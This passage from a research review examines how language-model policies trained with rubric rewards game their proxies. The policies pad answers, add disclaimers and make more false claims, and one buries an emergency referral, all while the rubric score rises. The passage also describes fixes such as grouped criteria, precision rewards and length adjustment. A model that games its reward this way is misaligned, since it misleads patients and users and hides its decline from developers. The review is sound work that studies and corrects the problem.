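To look for the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carry 90.2 per cent of the weight. About half of the total weight goes to specific assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The rest of the presence-based weight goes to lists of items, safety disclaimers, style, and the mere mention of a topic.

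Absence-based criteria require the judge to check that claims are correct or that a fault is absent. They carry 8.6 per cent of the weight, including 3.6 percentage points for correctness. The remaining 1.1 per cent fits neither group.

The reward therefore partly measured accuracy. A criterion for a particular fact rewards a true statement of that fact, and a few criteria test whether the answer contains errors. But the rubrics mostly lacked a penalty for false statements about anything else. This is close to the case that Cross and colleagues warn about, in which the proxy includes a quality but gives it too little weight to protect it.

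During the strong-judge medical run, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Multiplied by each group's share of the total weight, the gain added about 13.4 points to the rubric score and the loss subtracted less than 0.2. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, improved most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

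Even breaking down the rubric score by type of criterion would not have revealed the problem, because the score on the correctness criteria rose slightly, from 36.2 to 39.1 per cent, while the rubric-free rating for factual correctness fell.

The policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over this run and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether this growth accompanied the rubric gains. Hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, so pooling all the answers would be misleading. The researchers therefore subtracted each prompt's average from its measures. The table shows how the adjusted measures correlated over the course of training.

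| Measure | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As the policy met more presence-based criteria, it made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not change. This matches the theoretical case in which each added claim carries about the same risk of error.

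These correlations only weakly support a causal explanation. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in false claims. Two quantities that both grow during training also tend to correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a cause and suggest testing for one by reweighting the criteria or adding negative ones.

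In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that rubrics miss false content. They inserted one error of a known type, such as a wrong dose, into each of a set of model-written answers to medical questions and left the rest of the answer alone. The same grader scored both versions against the same rubric. On three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, the two versions often received identical scores, especially when the error concerned something the rubric's writer could not have anticipated. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80 per cent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

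Criteria that name specific facts catch some errors. Farrow and colleagues also graded 490 pairs of correct and false answers with rubrics made by RubricHub's method, in which 79 per cent of the criteria concerned specific facts. Among the pairs with the hardest errors to detect, the two answers received the same score in 3.6 per cent of cases. That share rose to 39 per cent when the fact-checking criteria were removed. The rubrics had an advantage here, because the model that wrote them had background information about the correct answer. A rubric can thus protect the facts it lists fairly well, but the policy can still add other false claims without losing reward.

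In two sample answers from Ryu and colleagues, the trained policy gave a sound answer and then added repetition or errors. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, it gave a reasonable reply, signed off as "Qwen", and then started over twice. It listed the same three antihistamines four times. Asked for the work done by a force around a circle, it correctly calculated 2π. It then added a "verification" step that wrongly claimed the force was conservative, which would make the work around any closed path zero. This contradicted its answer of 2π, which it then repeated. A rubric that checks only the method and the result would not penalize the extra step.

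### Adding a penalty for false and needless content

Ryu and colleagues tried the kinds of change that Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested. In medicine, giving absence-based criteria more weight raised the policy's win rate against the base model from 3.1 to 8.5 per cent. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, raised it only to 4.3 per cent. The small gain from reweighting suggests that the lopsided weights were not the whole cause.

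The paper's own method, FORK, splits the answer into sentences and uses the training judge to decide whether each is factually correct and to match sentences to criteria. Sentences that serve the same criterion share its credit, so repetition earns little, and a sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score, which stays low if either is low. A policy trained this way beat the base model on 68.0 per cent of medical prompts.

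Part of this gain comes from judging sentence by sentence. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the credit system with a plain question about whether each sentence was necessary, the win rate was still 44.0 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent when the judge gave the entire answer one verdict on correctness and one on necessity. A likely reason is that a single verdict treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with ten. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group fail the criterion, the policy gets no signal from it about which answer is least bad. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging by sentence, because the two rewards also combine their scores differently.

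Adding the omitted qualities to the reward need not lower the rubric score, so there seems to be little trade-off between them and the measured qualities here. With somewhat more weight on the rubric score, the FORK policy met 35.8 per cent of the criteria, against 35.7 per cent for the policy trained on the rubric alone. Its answers were less than half as long, so the padding was unnecessary for completeness. The fixed budget of effort in Wang and Huang's model fits this case poorly. The policy trained on the rubric alone seems to have padded its answers because its reward did not discourage padding.

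Ryu and colleagues also repeated their comparison with differently worded instructions for the rubric-free judge, and the policies trained for precision still did well. They left the policies trained on the rubric alone out of this check, so it does not show how much the original reversal depends on the wording. Removing one quality from an otherwise identical reward would more cleanly test the effect of omitting it.

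### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that training has stopped helping. The exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every saved version of the policy, whereas the self-internalization gap requires only the policy itself. The developers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

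$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) when the policy is given the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same average when it is given only the prompt. The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it generated the answers. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to generate such answers without the rubric.

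Answers written with the rubric in view are hard to match. On medical prompts, the panel scored the base model's answers at 0.75 before any training when the model could see the rubric, whereas the weak-judge policy never exceeded 0.38 without it.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's rubric-based reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak-judge runs, it came closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training judge's own reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it was no use for deciding when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also rule out answer length as the explanation, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. The method therefore works well for judge error in these experiments.

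They did not show that the gap detects omission, and the strong-judge medical run suggests that it does not. In that run the gap kept closing until the last saved version, which lost to the base model on 78.4 per cent of prompts under rubric-free judging. A developer who relied on the gap would have trained to the end. The gap can miss omissions because its target is whatever the policy writes when it tries to satisfy the same incomplete rubric. In the burn example, seeing the four criteria would lead the policy to add the warning about blisters but not to remove the butter, so the gap could close completely with the false advice still in the answer.

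## Clinical advice that gained on the checklist and lost on physicians' criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues traced the medical reversal mainly to qualities that their rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it mostly to how developers add up the criteria. In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can offset a missed decision. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding advice while failing to tell a patient clearly to seek help.

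### Two scores for the same answers

Both of the study's main measures come from HealthBench. OpenAI built this test with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 medical conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria. A language model decides whether an answer meets each one.

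Rubric coverage is the score, out of 100, on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on 34 other criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. The policy's reward came from RubricHub's medical rubrics rather than from either score, but coverage uses the same kind of detailed checklist.

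The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, so a model rather than physicians applied the physicians' criteria for appropriateness. The researchers compared its verdicts with 60,896 labels from physicians. Its agreement score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did as well as physicians at judging emergency referrals and worst at judging whether an answer had the right level of complexity, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57.

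The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 300 steps with GRPO and an ordinary weighted sum. Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested saved versions on 300 prompts, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, where appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It was 23.8 by the end.

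The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever," and two physician-written criteria apply. The first requires the answer to convey suitable urgency without alarm and to make the referral easy to find. The second requires it either to ask for the facts needed to decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained policy's answer was 10,890 characters long and met neither criterion. In another case, its advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

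The policy seems to have lost little medical knowledge. Its score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, fell only from 65.2 to 62.6. It lost more of its ability to give users the advice they needed in a form they could act on.

### How easy criteria compensate for a missed decision

A criterion adds the same amount to a weighted sum however hard it is to meet. Recognising that a newborn's fever needs urgent attention takes much more clinical judgement than reminding a parent to offer fluids. If the two criteria have equal weights, the policy gains as much reward from giving the reminder as from recognising the urgency, and the reminder is easier to learn.

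Developers often intend some criteria as requirements for every acceptable answer. One prompt that Gunjal and colleagues use to generate rubrics describes an answer that lacks an essential item as "invalid", but gives that item a weight of only 5. An answer can make up for the lost points by meeting an important item worth 4 and an optional one worth 1.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical language models, addresses a similar problem in evaluation. To avoid rewarding a few scattered successes, it gives an answer no credit unless the answer meets a minimum number of criteria. With 30 criteria and a minimum of 10, an answer that meets 9 scores zero and one that meets 20 scores 11/21, or 52 per cent. But the test doesn't require any particular criterion, so an answer that misses only the crucial decision still scores 20/21, or 95 per cent.

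### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

The repair in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts each prompt's criteria into between two and five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, where complying with a criterion that describes a fault means avoiding the fault. Let $W_G$ be the sum of the weights in group $G$, ignoring minus signs, and let $W$ be the total over all groups. The grouped reward is

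$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_G W_G \prod_{i \in G} q_i$$

Suppose the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. Under the ordinary sum with positive weights, expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$. A small increase in $p_i$ therefore adds reward at the fixed rate $w_i / \sum_i w_i$. Under grouping, if the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, it completes group $G$ with a probability equal to the product of the probabilities for that group's criteria. For a criterion $i$ in $G$, differentiating gives

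$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{grouped}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_G}{W} \prod_{j \in G,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

The value of meeting a criterion now depends on how likely the policy is to meet the others in its group. Meeting one criterion is worth almost nothing when the policy usually fails the rest of the group, but a lot when that criterion is the only one missing.

In an invented example, a fever rubric has six equally weighted criteria in two groups. The triage criteria are advising urgent assessment for a baby under three months, listing warning signs, and saying where to get help. The home-care criteria are giving advice on fluids, clothing and checking the temperature. The policy meets the urgent-assessment criterion with probability 0.2 and each of the other two triage criteria with probability 0.9. Raising any one of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.1/6, or about 0.017, to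 the ordinary reward. Under grouping, the same increase adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.041, for urgent assessment but only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009, for warning signs, which makes the crucial advice the better target for training.

Grouping does not remove compensation altogether, because the groups themselves still add up:

| Answer | Triage criteria met | Home-care criteria met | Ordinary sum | Grouped reward |
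|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B, without urgent assessment | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| C, without urgent assessment | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The ordinary sum ranks B above A, although B omits the most important advice. Grouping makes them equal, and only a larger weight on triage would put A ahead. A rubric from the study, on neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has the same weakness. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233, 59 of it for recognising the emergency. An answer that fails that group but meets every criterion in the other three still earns 174/233, or 75 per cent.

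ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the credit for the whole group. In the car-accident rubric, presenting the situation as non-urgent cancels the credit for recognizing the emergency. The training judge returns one verdict for each paragraph. The researchers added the failure clauses because no criterion in the original lists forbade burying the decision under unrequested material or recommending a needless high-risk test, so grouping the criteria would not have penalized either fault.

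### Testing the reward before training

Before training a policy, the researchers checked which behaviors the reward encouraged. They edited the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Ordinary sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
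| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the ordinary sum, merely mentioning a relevant item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase produced. A policy that made both changes would likely score higher overall.

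Grouping the unchanged criteria eliminated the gain from naming an item, as the derivation predicts, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. This is probably because the base model's answers already failed many groups, and an answer cannot lose credit for a group it has already failed. Grouping therefore seems to work mainly by reducing the reward for padding. Only ProRubric, which has clauses against such faults, penalized the needless test.

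### Training results and other explanations

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on each version of the reward. Apart from the base model's, the figures are averages of three runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary sum, shorter limit on answers | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
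| Ordinary sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Ordinary sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Ordinary sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
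| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric scored 10.8 points higher on appropriateness than the ordinary sum and also raised coverage, but its appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the base model's. On "My baby has a fever", the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both physician-written criteria. Judges working without a rubric disagreed about whether the policy improved on the base model. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model in 33 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80 per cent.

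ProRubric still rewards long answers. The researchers added relevant but unrequested material to some of the base model's answers. On the 35 medical answers in their closest comparison, adding this material at the end raised the ordinary reward by 41.4 points and ProRubric's by 48.8. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the trained policy's answers, which are still more than three times their original length.

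Length alone doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness. Halving the limit on answer length made the answers 42 per cent shorter but recovered only about one point. These answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so the test shows little about how answers of the base model's length would score. ProRubric provides stronger evidence, because its answers were longer than those written under the shorter limit and scored almost ten points higher.

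Reweighting the criteria did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness was slightly lower than under the original weights.

Under the ordinary sum, a KL penalty protected appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage. Appropriateness was just 27.9 at $\beta = 0.01$. It recovered to 49.3 at $\beta = 0.04$, but the gain in coverage shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. The penalty worked better with ProRubric, keeping appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5 at $\beta = 0.01$, with answers of about 4,900 characters. Developers who care about both measures might reasonably prefer this policy to the one trained with ProRubric alone.

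To check the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.6-luna rescore the same answers. It ranked the methods in nearly the same order, although its scores were much lower. Scores from Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8. Before training, Doubao-lite credited 27.5 per cent of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. After training on the ordinary sum, that share rose to between 44 and 46 per cent. The policy may have learned to satisfy the training judge's family, in which case judge error caused some of the damage. This check cannot rule that out because the researchers changed only the judge used for evaluation.

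The training data alone did not cause the decline. The researchers also trained the base model to imitate sample answers supplied with RubricHub, each chosen for the best rubric score out of six attempts. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, far above every policy in the table, and coverage matched ProRubric's. Other scores fell, including MedQA by 5.7 points. Because this test also replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, it does not isolate the weighted sum as the cause.

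### How much the weighted sum explains

Training on the ordinary sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 points, or 32 per cent of the loss. This is the cleanest evidence for compensation, although the gain varied from 3.5 to 14.5 points across the three pairs of runs. With Qwen3-8B, grouping recovered 35 per cent of the loss.

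Failure clauses seem to add less. Removing them from ProRubric lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The true effect could be larger, because the text filter used to delete the clauses missed some of them. However, GPT-5.6-luna scored the policy trained on grouped, unchanged criteria at 22.4 and the ProRubric policy at 20.3, so by its scores the rewriting and the clauses brought no benefit.

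Strict grouping isn't essential either. When each ProRubric group could earn partial credit on a four-level scale, the appropriateness score was 36.3, almost the same as with all-or-nothing credit. Having the judge read the original checklist and give the answer one mark from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points, as much as ProRubric did. The researchers take this as further evidence against adding up separate verdicts. It is weaker evidence than the grouping result, because a judge that gives one overall mark can also consider faults that aren't on the checklist.

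In one run, the researchers kept the ordinary sum but added a criterion to every rubric for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose by 8.2 points, recovering 29 per cent of the loss, and coverage did not fall. They left this criterion out of their method, ProRubric, because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason to exclude it when comparing methods, but the overlap also makes this run the best test of omission, since it shows directly what happens when developers put the omitted quality into the reward.

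The added criterion worked even though the training judge applied it poorly. The judge marked it unmet on 54 per cent of the base model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of the verdicts sampled from these as unwarranted. The criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. In practice, it mostly discouraged padding. Adding rubric terms to an answer raised the rate of unmet verdicts to 81.7 per cent, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1 per cent.

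By DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, grouping the criteria and adding one for the omitted quality recovered about the same amount. Together they recovered 17.1 points, or 61 per cent of the loss, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains. GPT-5.6-luna's scores give the researchers' explanation more support, because grouping recovered about 41 per cent of the loss and the added criterion only 19 per cent. Compensation therefore has slightly better support in these experiments. But the claim in the paper's abstract that "the medical criteria are not to blame" goes too far, because adding one criterion to an ordinary sum also reduced the damage. A large part of the loss remains after both repairs.

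The two explanations are compatible. The reward did not measure appropriateness in any run without the extra criterion, and according to the covariance formula, appropriateness falls at first if less appropriate answers tend to receive higher rewards. Developers can change that relationship by adding a criterion or combining the existing ones differently. We can learn little from either change about the false claims that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the researchers did not count factual errors.

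### Results outside medicine

The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. They compared the fields on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's circumstances, avoids needless or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the base model on these criteria. The next two columns give the percentage of rubric-free comparisons that the base model won against the policy trained on the ordinary sum, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The last column gives the reward for naming an item without discussing it.

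| Field | Change, ordinary sum | Change, ProRubric | Base model wins, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base model wins, GPT-5.6-luna | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.3 |

In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers. Training had made the answers more complete but much more repetitive, and the share that passed the criterion on needless material fell by about 35 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro penalized needless material when it applied that criterion alone, but still preferred the longer answers overall. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the shorter ones. Whether the science policy got worse therefore depends on how much a reader values completeness over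 brevity. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy overall, and most of the drop in its scores on the general criteria again came from needless material.

No physician compared whole answers from the trained medical policies with the base model's. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a similar review of OpenAI's own models. A panel of physicians compared the models' answers with answers by other physicians on accuracy, communication, completeness and other qualities. Such a review would be especially useful here, where two model judges disagree so much.

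The researchers attribute the differences between fields to what each rubric rewards. Medical criteria often reward an answer for mentioning something, so padding is easy. Science criteria require particular derivations, and 195 of 300 attempts to name an item without discussing it left the science reward unchanged. In every field, though, a policy could still earn reward by adding relevant but unrequested material. The difference in rubrics explains why medicine suffered most, but not why writing improved, since unrequested material earned about as much reward in writing (18.9 points) as in dialogue (17.9). The researchers leave that question open, but suggest that writing policies may work new material into the answer instead of adding it at the end.

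The science results also limit the case against the weighted sum. Grouping the original science criteria, scoring them as one list, or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so most of the benefit in science came from combining new wording with grouping. The science rubrics also had only about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with roughly 30 in the other fields, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

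### HealthBench's adjustment for answer length

OpenAI now corrects its own HealthBench scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduced the adjustment in April, on the grounds that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria and that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers more useful. To set its size, OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and estimated how the score changed with length. For an average answer of $L$ characters, the adjusted score is

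$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - a\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

The length penalty $a$ is 2.99 points on the main HealthBench test, 3.92 on its harder subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on how clinicians use language models. It is only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses the physicians' shared criteria. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

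Adjusting scores for answer length can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 and GPT-5 scores 63.1 before adjustment. GPT-5.1's answers average 4,222 characters, and its score drops 13.3 points to 50.9. GPT-5's answers average 2,904 characters, and its score drops only to 57.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the same length penalties. It also recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the strongest models, because scores on the original test are nearly high enough for noise to hide further progress.

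Under this rule, the coverage gain in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would not have counted as an improvement. The deduction for about 920 extra characters would offset the 5.5-point gain, and the policy added about 8,700. OpenAI fitted the deduction to its own models, whose answers are much shorter, so an exact adjusted score for this policy would mean little. The rule also measures only length, so a 2,000-character answer that leaves the emergency advice until its last line receives no deduction.

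## Experiments that remove one quality from the reward

In the clinical experiments, researchers tested for omission by adding a criterion for the missing quality. In a leave-one-out test, or ablation, researchers instead remove one score from the reward, train again, and compare the two policies.

A before-and-after comparison can show that a quality fell during training, but not why. The reward may have left the quality out, or the training data, longer answers or judge error may have lowered it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a quality can fall even when the reward includes it. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat rubrics that included criteria for conciseness, and the policy's score on those criteria fell steadily while its total reward rose. Comparing two runs whose rewards differ in only one term isolates the effect of that term, apart from chance variation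 between runs. Researchers also need to measure the base model to tell whether leaving the term out made the quality worse or only prevented it from improving.

### Relevance, factuality and completeness

Wu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. Their policy was T5-large, a small model by current standards, first trained on 1,000 sample answers to answer questions using supplied passages. Annotators marked errors in its answers, and the three reward models described earlier learned from those annotations. The relevance model gives +1 to each sub-sentence it classifies as free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and −1 to the others. The factuality model scores each sentence the same way, giving −1 if it detects a claim that is wrong or that the passages do not support. The completeness model learned from pairs of answers where one left out less information than the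 other. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

The researchers then removed one reward model at a time. The first two scores below are the percentages of sub-sentences and sentences, respectively, that the reward models judged free of error. The completeness score has no natural scale, so only differences between completeness scores are meaningful.

| Reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length compared with base model |
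|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Without relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 | 1.85 |
| Without factuality | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.18 | 0.81 |
| Without completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Each quality scored lower without its own reward model than with it. Relevance and factuality also fell well below the base model, as the theory predicts for qualities that compete with the rewarded ones. Completeness rose from 0.07 to 0.12 even when nothing in the reward measured it, but this was less than half of the possible gain.

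Removing the factuality reward also lowered completeness below the base model's level, although the reward still included completeness. Without the factuality reward, the policy tended to answer directly and ignore the passages, so its answers lost supporting detail as well as accuracy. Relevance rose by 20 points in the same run. The factuality reward therefore helped completeness but competed with relevance.

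The policies differed in how they answered a question about the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. The passages gave only a total for the whole disaster, about $2 billion, which included compensation and scrapping. The policy trained on all three rewards described the accident and gave this total correctly. The policy trained without the relevance reward recounted the salvage at length and stated the total twice. The one trained without the factuality reward claimed that raising the ship alone had cost $2 billion. The one trained without the completeness reward gave the correct total but left out the accident. It also gave a sister ship's delivery date as the *Costa Concordia*'s, even though its training included the factuality reward.

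The same reward models supplied both the training rewards and the scores in the table, and they make many mistakes. The factuality model classified 77.8 per cent of sentences correctly, and the relevance model 69.6 per cent of sub-sentences. A policy may learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which would inflate its scores for the qualities it trained on. Comparing the base model with a policy trained without a given reward model avoids this problem, because neither was trained on that reward model. The falls in relevance and factuality below the base model are therefore more reliable than the gains elsewhere in the table. Wu and colleagues averaged three training runs for each reward, but human annotators judged only the policy trained on all three reward models.

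Lowering the weight on a quality can have the opposite effect from removing it. When the researchers lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, factuality on a separate set of questions rose from 76.0 to 86.0 per cent. Removing relevance completely lowered factuality from 82.5 to 77.1 per cent. The measurement may explain part of this reversal. Annotators did not check irrelevant passages for factual errors, so the factuality model was trained on little text of the kind that the policy produced without the relevance reward.

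### Factual precision without detail or relevance

The medical policies described earlier gained completeness and lost accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the reward measures accuracy and a policy might respond by saying less or changing the subject. The paper uses an automatic checker, VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence for each one. If VeriScore finds support for $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the answer's factual precision is $F/T$.

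Suppose one answer makes ten claims, seven of them correct, and another makes two claims, both correct. The longer answer gives the reader five more correct claims, but its precision is 0.70, compared with 1.00 for the shorter answer. A policy trained on precision would learn to prefer the shorter one.

The reward used in training has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,P$$

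The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third, $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant, although the judge assesses their general quality too.

The extra 1 also favours longer answers slightly. On the first term alone, the two-claim answer scores 2/3 (0.67) and the ten-claim answer, with seven correct claims, scores 7/11 (0.64). If eight of the ten claims were correct, the longer answer would score higher, at 0.73 to 0.67, despite its lower precision. With seven correct claims, adding the detail term at $\lambda = 0.1$ also puts the longer answer ahead, at 0.84 to 0.78. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the shorter answer still scores higher.

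Chen and colleagues trained a policy on each of several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
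| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone increased detail, measured by the number of supported claims, even though the reward omitted detail. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, while total claims fell by about 12 per cent. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped.

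The model did lose detail before reinforcement learning, when the researchers had it write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision probably contributed, but the model also learned a new answer format at this stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Relevance fell more than detail. The win rate dropped to 43.5 per cent under precision alone and to 36.9 per cent when the researchers added the detail term. They found that the second policy had raised both precision and detail, but made its answers less useful, by adding true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a policy was asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts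 about immigration law.

Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6. This suggests that the policy could stay on the question with little loss of accuracy. When the reward already included detail, adding relevance lowered precision more, by 7.4 points, and lowered supported claims by 5.5. Some of that loss probably came from removing off-topic statements that had inflated both scores.

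The win rate resembles the relevance term, since both compare the policy's answer with the original model's. The researchers used a different, stronger judge for the win rate, which makes it less likely that the policy merely learned one judge's preferences. They had no human judgements. Both judges assess overall quality, so the experiment can't separate relevance from other things that make an answer helpful.

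### Rewards for grounding and coverage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, ran a similar test with a stricter accuracy reward, which they call grounding. An answer earns 1 if every factual sentence in it has support, and 0 otherwise. A longer answer gains nothing under this rule to offset its extra risk. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of support, an answer with two claims earns the reward 90 per cent of the time, and one with ten claims earns it 60 per cent.

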